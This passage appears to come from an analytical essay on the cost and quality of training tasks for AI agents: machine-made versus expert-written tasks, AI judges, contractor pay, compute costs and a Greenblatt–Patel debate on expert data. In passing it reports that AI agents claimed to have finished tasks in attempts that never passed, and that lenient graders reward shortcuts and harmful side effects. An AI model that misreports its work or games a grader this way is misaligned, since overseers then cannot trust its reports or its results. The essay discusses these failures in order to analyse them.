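*Autodata* (2026) likewise compares machine-made data with other machine-made data. In its experiments on scientific reasoning, a model learned more from 9,000 harder problems made by an improved generator than from 18,000 problems that included those 9,000 and an older set. So quality can matter more than quantity even when extra tasks cost almost nothing.

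*Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) argues that much of the existing data has this same flaw. More than 90% of the samples it examined involved only simple information retrieval or sequences in which no step depended on another. A model could train on thousands of such tasks without learning to keep track of a long task.

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to measure the difference by estimating a "synthesis discount" for machine-made data. If a machine-made task teaches a model a fraction *d* of what an expert task would, it is the better buy when:

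$$\frac{\text{cost of machine-made task}}{d} < \text{cost of expert task}$$

A machine-made task costs $9.70 and an expert one costs $2,000, so the machine-made task has to be only about 0.5% as useful for training to be equally cost-effective. This assumes that the value of tasks adds up, but two hundred variations on a hotel booking won't teach a model to estimate what a company is worth.

### How a judge's mistakes reach the model

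The main objection to AI judges is that the model being trained learns their mistakes. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), a strong model attempted 3,000 machine-made web tasks, and Gemini 3 Pro judged which attempts had succeeded. A smaller model then learned to copy the 2,322 that passed, including any flawed ones Gemini had accepted.

Reinforcement learning can amplify an AI judge's mistakes, as it does with gaps in software tests. If the judge misses side effects, an agent that posts a private update to the whole company gets the same reward as one that sends it to the right person, and might finish sooner. Adding a second judge helps only if it catches errors the first one misses.

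Developers reply that executable checks don't depend on a judge noticing mistakes. CrossEnv's rules inspect the databases after each attempt, and its reward subtracts points if the agent violated conditions it was supposed to preserve. A rule that only one channel may receive a message will catch a message in the wrong channel every time. Such checks also don't rely on the agent's own account. In tests by Li and colleagues, 92% of agents' claims to have finished came from attempts that never passed.

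Automated checks work well for tasks with a clear final state, but they can only cover what somebody thought to include. When one model writes the task, the solution and the rules, the same misreading of the job can appear in all three, and the reference run will still pass. Grading software can also have ordinary bugs. Li and colleagues had to fix three faults in their earlier benchmark that stopped some tasks from producing a score, and they separated the grader from the agent to protect the hidden test data.

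Executable checks also don't cover the work people most want AI to judge. A script can check whether a presentation has ten slides, but not whether it makes a convincing case. For such work, a developer can have people decide what counts as success and have a model look for the evidence.

### An AI reviewer and two people

In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), people write the tasks and grading criteria, and an AI checks the work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks based on their own jobs, using authentic files. Each task has five assignments that build on one another. The professionals also wrote 16,125 criteria, about 27 per assignment, and for each one they specified one expected result and the evidence needed to confirm it. An AI evaluator opens the submitted files and compares them with those expectations, so it never has to work out the answer itself.

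An AI agent also reviews every task before it enters the benchmark. It looks for leaked answers, inauthentic files and criteria that nobody could verify, then attempts the whole task through the same interface as the models under test. The agent thus does some of the most time-consuming checking, including part of what a blind solve would do. Two randomly assigned people still review each task, and either they or the agent can send it back to its author.

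Even with expert criteria, the evaluator has to be very accurate, because an assignment passes only if it meets every criterion. If the evaluator wrongly rejected 1% of criteria, each independently, a perfect submission with 27 criteria would fail 24% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the evaluator could wrongly reject only about one criterion in 500.

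## What companies pay, and whether expert labour limits progress

How carefully a supplier can check a task depends on what the buyer pays for it. Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed in early 2026 said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. One founder thought $20,000 would be rare but possible, and that figure came up mainly for very complex software engineering. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as deals that let the supplier sell the same task to other laboratories.

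Founders who sell tasks have a reason to make high prices sound normal, but a researcher at a newer laboratory that buys tasks gave the same range.

The environment can add a lot to the cost of each task. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of a website, and one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a faithful copy of something as complicated as Slack. If 200 tasks share the environment, it adds $100 per task in the first case and $1,500 in the second. One laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers use AI to build buggy copies that are useless for training, so somebody has to check the environment as well as the tasks.

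### How many hours a price covers

Most of what buyers pay goes to the people who do the work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build large general-purpose models. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same report, Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. If other suppliers do the same, we can estimate how much labour a task price covers:

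$$\text{hours covered} = \frac{\text{price} \times \text{labour share}}{\text{hourly pay}}$$

Pay varies widely. Dagens PS found an average of $111 an hour on Mercor's site in September 2026, with advertised ranges of $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $60 to $150 for lawyers. A month later, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The average AI trainer earns $31 an hour, according to Mercor's summary of data from job sites.

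| Price of a task | Hours at $31 | Hours at $100 | Hours at $250 | Hours at $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $2,000 | 43 | 13 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| $20,000 | 430 | 133 | 53 | 33 |

These hours have to cover writing, solving, checking and the work lost on rejected tasks. If checking doubles the labour and 80% of tasks pass, at $100 an hour the author has 5.3 hours for a $2,000 task and about half an hour for a $200 task. The cheapest tasks must therefore be short, mostly drafted by AI, adapted from a template, or lightly checked.

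Most of the benchmark projects described earlier would fall in the upper part of the price range. If labour costs $100 an hour and makes up two-thirds of the price, AgentHorizon's 4.4 hours per usable recording would come to about $660. The research and document tasks that took 9 to 18 hours to build would cost $1,350 to $2,700 each, and a FrontierCode task of more than 40 hours would cost at least $6,000. The fully checked 20-hour task in the earlier example would sell for $3,000, because the $2,000 calculated there covered only wages.

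A supplier can afford more checking if it sells the same task several times. Five sales at $1,000 bring in $5,000, enough for about 33 hours at $100 an hour. Barber and Denain don't say whether the usual range refers to exclusive deals, so some tasks may take much more labour than the table suggests.

### How reliable the pay figures are

Mercor advertises its rates to attract experts, and Dagens PS reports that many workers in the industry earn less than advertised. Mercor's figure for total payments looks more trustworthy, because it is close to a separate estimate based on revenue. The company says on its site that it pays out over $4 million a day. Its revenue reached a rate of $2 billion a year in June, and if it paid out two-thirds of that, payments would be about $3.7 million a day.

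At $111 an hour, $4 million pays for about 36,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 4,500 people. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), which announced an investment round that valued Mercor at $20 billion, chief executive Brendan Foody says the company's network has more than five million experts, so most of them must get very little paid work.

Paid hours can also differ from hours worked. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist, under the pseudonym Victoria, whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for assignments that ran over. The buyer may get some free labour this way, but a reviewer who loses money by being thorough has a reason to stop early. The incentive is probably worst for long tasks, because it's hard to predict how long a proper check will take.

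### When reviewers are the bottleneck

Barber and Denain's interviewees said the industry's main bottleneck is maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder said that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to do their work, and had trouble finding people to oversee them.

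According to Dagens PS, Foody described a different shortage to Fast Company, saying that laboratories want three to four times as much as Mercor can supply. He has an interest in making demand sound strong, but both accounts could be true if the scarce people are those who can supervise and review.

If reviewers were scarce, verification would limit a project's output as well as add to its labour. Suppose a project has 10 reviewers and checking a task takes as long as producing it. The reviewers can keep up with only 10 authors, even if more are available. If the reviewers worked twice as fast, the labour per task would fall by only 25%, from 2 hours per production hour to 1.5, but the project could take on 10 more authors and double its output.

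Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the work, rose from 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and 茄子 reports that the company predicts 56% by 2030. Contractors would then receive at most 44% of revenue, and a $2,000 task would pay for 8.8 hours of work at $100 an hour instead of 13.3.

Mercor could get there by using AI for more of the checking. Foody says the company already spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries. But he doesn't say how much of that spending goes to checking, and the salaries exclude the much larger payments to contractors.

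### What it costs to train on a task

Buyers also have to consider the computing that a bad task would waste. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, explain the estimate of $2,400 per task mentioned earlier. They wrote it for Mechanize, which benefits if laboratories pay more for tasks. The calculation has four steps:

1. A model writes 500,000 tokens in each attempt at a task.
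2. At $15 per million tokens, the price of output from xAI's Grok 4, an attempt costs $7.50.
3. The model makes 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, for a total of $480.
4. The laboratory uses the task in five research or production runs, which brings the total to $2,400.

The figure of 500,000 tokens was a forecast for August 2026. Erdil and colleagues made the calculation in 2025, when attempts at the most advanced training tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they extrapolated a trend of fivefold growth per year. At the 2025 length, the total is $480, so they thought spending much less than $500 on a task was already inefficient, and they expected laboratories to pay a few thousand dollars within a year. Barber and Denain's interviews took place about halfway through that year, when most prices were still lower.

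Erdil and colleagues argue that data and computing are complements, so a laboratory that spends heavily on one and little on the other wastes most of its money. They compare buying cheap tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They expected laboratories to move from automatically generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months on a subject.

This is a good reason to avoid faulty tasks, but it doesn't show that a laboratory should spend about as much on tasks as on computing. If a $10 machine-made task is sound and teaches the same skill as a $2,000 handmade one, spending the extra $1,990 saves no computing. The right amount to spend on a task depends on how much another dollar would improve it.

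Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates a much lower computing cost than Mechanize does. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) gives his figure as $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task. He allows for 100 to 1,000 attempts, similar to the 320 in Mechanize's calculation, but only $0.10 to $1 for each, so nearly all the disagreement is about the cost of an attempt. Greenblatt expects laboratories to train on many smaller tasks, and points out that they pay less for computing than they charge customers, perhaps a third as much.

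The choice between price and cost depends on whether the laboratory could have sold the computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. Customers therefore paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them. At that ratio, tokens priced at $2,400 would cost about $350 to produce. But Anthropic says that customers wanted more computing than it had. When that is true, training uses capacity the company could have sold, so the price is the better measure.

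One reader of Redwood Research's article thought Greenblatt's estimate was too low by a factor of 10 to 100, because a training run might have 100 steps with about 100 attempts in each. But those 10,000 attempts would normally be spread over many different tasks.

How much checking is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of an attempt. The table extends the earlier calculation to other costs per attempt. As before, it assumes that 20% of tasks are faulty and that checking catches them all. It also assumes 320 attempts per task and reviewers who earn $100 an hour.

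| Cost of an attempt | Computing per task | Average saving from checking | Checking time that the saving covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $32 | $6 | 4 minutes |
| $1 | $320 | $64 | 38 minutes |
| $7.50 | $2,400 | $480 | 4.8 hours |
| $48 | $15,360 | $3,072 | 31 hours |

The last row uses the average cost of an attempt in the previous section's benchmark of long terminal tasks. An 8-hour blind solve pays for itself in saved computing once an attempt costs more than $12.50. Mechanize's argument therefore applies best to long tasks, which also take the most labour to check. For a short task, the better reason to check carefully is that a lenient grader can teach the model a shortcut, regardless of what the attempts cost.

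### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang argue that laboratories already spend more on human data than on computing. Their paper, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, adds up the estimated 2024 revenue of the major data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1.

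The two totals cover different things. Zhu and Kang counted all of the suppliers' revenue, whatever the data was used for, including data that laboratories bought for research. For computing, they counted only the final training run of each model and left out earlier experiments, failed runs and the cost of building data centres. The comparison is therefore between nearly all the spending on data and a small part of the spending on computing. The data total also leaves out data that laboratories produce with their own staff, which would raise it.

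They also report that data costs grew by a factor of 88 from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew by a factor of 1.3. They attribute most of the growth in data costs to Mercor, which grew from about $1 million to $100 million. But Scale AI alone had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, so an extra $99 million at Mercor can't have multiplied the industry's total by 88. The figure may be an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny company as much weight as a large one.

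One of Zhu and Kang's two case studies is MiniMax-M1, a Chinese model that cost about $500,000 to train with reinforcement learning on roughly 140,000 examples. They assumed that a human label would cost $100 per example, for a total of $14 million, or 28 times the cost of computing. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 examples, or 167 times the $360 cost of computing. They point out that data would still cost more than computing in both cases if their estimates were ten times too high.

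But the $14 million is what the examples would have cost if people had labelled every one, which isn't necessarily what MiniMax paid. The company's accounts, as reported by Epoch AI, show that it spent $142 million on computing for research and development in the first nine months of 2025. The $500,000 final run was less than 0.4% of that. Even if MiniMax had spent $14 million on labels, that would have been about a tenth of what it spent on research computing.

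The same accounts put an upper limit of $86 million on MiniMax's spending on data from suppliers. That was the total for everything other than computing and staff, and it was about 60% of spending on research computing. At Z.ai, another Chinese developer, the equivalent total was $48 million in the first half of 2025, compared with $183 million for research computing. Both totals also include costs such as marketing and offices, so actual data spending was probably much lower.

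Zhu and Kang's ratio cannot hold for Anthropic's budget as a whole. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) reports that computing and infrastructure accounted for $7.33 billion of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025. The other $5.32 billion had to cover data, staff, sales and everything else.

Greenblatt estimates that laboratories spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. The public figures for Anthropic fit this quite well. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year, which would be about $500 million in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion in that half-year on computing for training, research and internal use, or about 12 times as much. However, we don't know whether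 Anthropic spent what it had discussed on environments, or how much it spent on other kinds of human data.

| What the comparison includes | Computing | Human data | Computing per dollar of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang: final runs of six models, suppliers' whole revenue, 2024 | – | – | $0.32 |
| Zhu and Kang: final run of MiniMax-M1, assumed labels | $0.5 million | $14 million | $0.04 |
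| MiniMax: nine months of research computing, the same assumed labels | $142 million | $14 million | $10 |
| Anthropic: research and internal computing, half of the reported plan for environments | $5.93 billion | $0.5 billion | $12 |

A budget share of this size still buys a lot of expert work. Redwood Research calculates that $1 billion would pay for 10 million environments at $100 each, or 100,000 at $10,000. With the labour share and pay used above, $1 billion covers about 6.7 million hours, enough for 330,000 fully checked tasks at 20 hours each or 830,000 unchecked tasks at 8 hours each. A leading laboratory can therefore afford to double the labour on each task, but the same budget then covers fewer tasks.

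Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimate what it would cost to pay people to write all of a model's training text from scratch. For 64 models released between 2016 and 2024, their estimates are 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model, even assuming very low wages.

The total is so large because there is so much text. Writing a trillion words at 1,000 words an hour would take a billion hours, about 270 times what Mercor's contractors worked in the first half of 2026. Kandpal and Raffel use their estimate to argue that developers should pay the people who wrote the text. The estimate doesn't measure what developers spend on feedback, because most of the text comes from books, websites and code that people wrote for other reasons.

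### Could a small share of the budget still be essential?

Even if data takes up only 5% or 10% of the budget, progress might stop without it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Greenblatt in August 2026, in *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. They were debating whether AI systems that can do AI research might soon compress several years of progress into one. If progress depends on experts passing on what they know, people would still limit how fast such systems could make progress.

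Patel thinks expert data underlies most of today's progress. He says that since GPT-3, an industry worth tens of billions of dollars has collected expert judgement in coding, law and other fields and turned it into RL environments and worked examples. He argues that improving GPT-3.5's coding in 2022 without human experts would have been very difficult. To show how much buyers value this work, he cites a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize.

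Greenblatt agrees that human labour matters, but thinks the amount matters much less. In his view, RL environments have improved since 2024 mainly because developers have learned which ones to build and how to structure them, and because AI now does much of the building. He thinks that removing the last two doublings of expert data, which would leave a quarter of it, wouldn't make a huge difference. He also argues that if the high price of data shows that it drives progress, then spending 10 or 20 times as much on computing shows that computing drives progress more.

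Patel replies that laboratories spend more on computing than on data partly because it is easier to buy more computing. He compares data with oil, which accounts for about 1.5% of GDP although the economy would halt without it. In Barber and Denain's interviews, suppliers said they struggled to produce more tasks without lowering quality, which supports his first point. When a buyer can't get more of something, its share of the budget can greatly understate what another unit would be worth.

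But the oil comparison is about losing all the data, while Greenblatt is talking about having less of it. He has since made his claim more precise, saying that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company's spending on experts who label or make individual data points had stayed at about $100 million a year. At 20 hours per task, $100 million a year would still buy 33,000 fully checked tasks.

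A simple formula shows how both of them could be right. Suppose the rate of progress depends on data spending *S* like this, with everything else fixed:

$$\text{progress} = k \times S^{\alpha}$$

Here *k* is a constant and *α* measures how strongly progress responds to spending. With no data there is no progress, as Patel's comparison suggests. If cutting a company's spending from $1 billion to $100 million slowed its progress by 25%, *α* would be about 0.125. Doubling the spending would then speed up progress by only 9%.

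This also limits what cheaper verification could achieve. If checking accounts for half the cost of every task, making it free without losing quality would let a company buy twice as many tasks. On Greenblatt's view, that would speed up progress by at most about 9%. On Patel's view, the gain could be much larger in fields where models have had little expert data.

Chinese laboratories don't offer a real test of the $100 million cap. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, an average of about $83 million each. That figure leaves out whatever they spend on data in China. They also differ from American laboratories in many other ways, so we can't attribute any gap in performance to the data.

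### How far skills transfer

The deeper disagreement is about how well models can work in fields where experts haven't trained them. Patel argues that very clever people are often ineffective in fields they don't know, and gives the example of putting a bright new graduate in charge of negotiations with Iran. Greenblatt replies that a person who learns quickly would do a pretty good job after practising and talking to people for a while. He expects models to learn this general skill by training in many environments where they have to adapt as they go, and then to use it in places such as a chip factory.

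Greenblatt's own example of reading a large code base partly supports both sides. He thinks a current model can learn about as much in an hour as a person would in a few weeks, but then levels off well below someone who has worked on the code for two years. Laboratories presumably pay experts for the kind of judgement that this person has and the model lacks. Greenblatt expects the gap to narrow, since earlier models could match only about a day of human study.

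Greenblatt also has the impression that Anthropic hasn't hired large numbers of mathematicians or security experts to label data, although its models keep improving in both fields. This is good evidence that models can improve without much expert labelling when software can check a formal proof or test whether an attack on a program works. It is less relevant to company valuations or legal strategies, which software can't check in the same way. Greenblatt's better evidence is that models have also improved a lot at tasks that are hard to check, such as writing essays. But laboratories have paid for feedback on writing since InstructGPT, so it's unclear how much of that improvement came from people.

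### How much data alignment needs

Jacob Hilton, one of the WebGPT researchers, asked a similar question about alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) in *How much alignment data will we need in the long run?* (2022). He points out that the quality control developers need depends on the amount of data. If a small amount is enough, they can scrutinise every item and perhaps involve the public in choosing the data. If they need a lot, they have to delegate the work, train and motivate the people who do it, and guard against deliberate errors.

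Hilton worries that ordinary mistakes could be as dangerous as the difficult ones alignment researchers usually study. Researchers might design an excellent method for supervising very capable models, but the people using it might carry it out badly.

One commenter suggested aiming for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback, so that aligning a model would cost very little extra. At that scale, the doubling rule hardly matters. If people spend 300 hours producing the data and ten times as long checking it, the total is 3,300 hours, or $330,000 at $100 an hour. Mercor's contractors together work more than 3,300 hours in a few hours. Laboratories could easily afford that much checking for a project this small, but it would be impossible at the same ratio for the millions of hours of work they buy each year.

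Hilton shares the intuition that developers may eventually need little alignment data, but he also sees a reason they might need more. As models improve, people will give them harder and more specialised tasks, and he thinks describing the right behaviour may then take more information. An accountant and a surgeon, for example, want different things from an assistant, and neither could write the other's instructions.

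Another objection was that researchers can't get perfect data, so they should design methods that work with what they can get. Hilton answered that the leading proposals for supervising advanced AI also depend on sufficiently good data. He expects developers to collect both a large, rougher set and a small, carefully checked one, and asks which combination would make a model safe.

### Experiments that could settle the argument

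Patel and Jerry Han, a college student, plan to train models on the best data available from each year between 2019 and 2026, using the best current training methods. They will also train models on 2026 data using each year's methods. This should show how much of the improvement came from data and how much from methods.

Patel's experiment won't show how much improvement came from expert labour, as Greenblatt pointed out. He thinks text collections for pretraining have improved mostly because researchers learned to filter web pages better, and very little because experts wrote new material. In the experiment, that improvement would be counted as coming from data, although a few researchers with enough computing power could have produced it.

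Greenblatt suggested comparing a model post-trained with the best current methods, internet data and very little expert labour to one post-trained with 2024 methods and a large amount of expert labour. He expects the first model to do quite well.

That comparison has a flaw too, because current methods write tasks and grade answers with AI models that have already learned from years of expert feedback. The model with few experts might therefore do well because of labour the laboratory had paid for earlier. To avoid this, the laboratory would have to start with models and graders that had never received expert feedback in a particular field, such as tax law.

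A laboratory could then hold the methods and computing fixed and vary the expert hours. For example, it could train one model on no tax tasks, another on 1,000 and a third on 10,000. If the model trained on none came close to the others on real tax work, Greenblatt would be right about transfer. If it stayed far behind however much computing the laboratory added, the result would support Patel.

The same set-up could test whether verification is worth its cost. 80,000 hours of expert labour would buy either 10,000 unchecked tasks or 4,000 fully checked ones. A laboratory could train one model on each set and see which does better on tax work that neither model was trained on.
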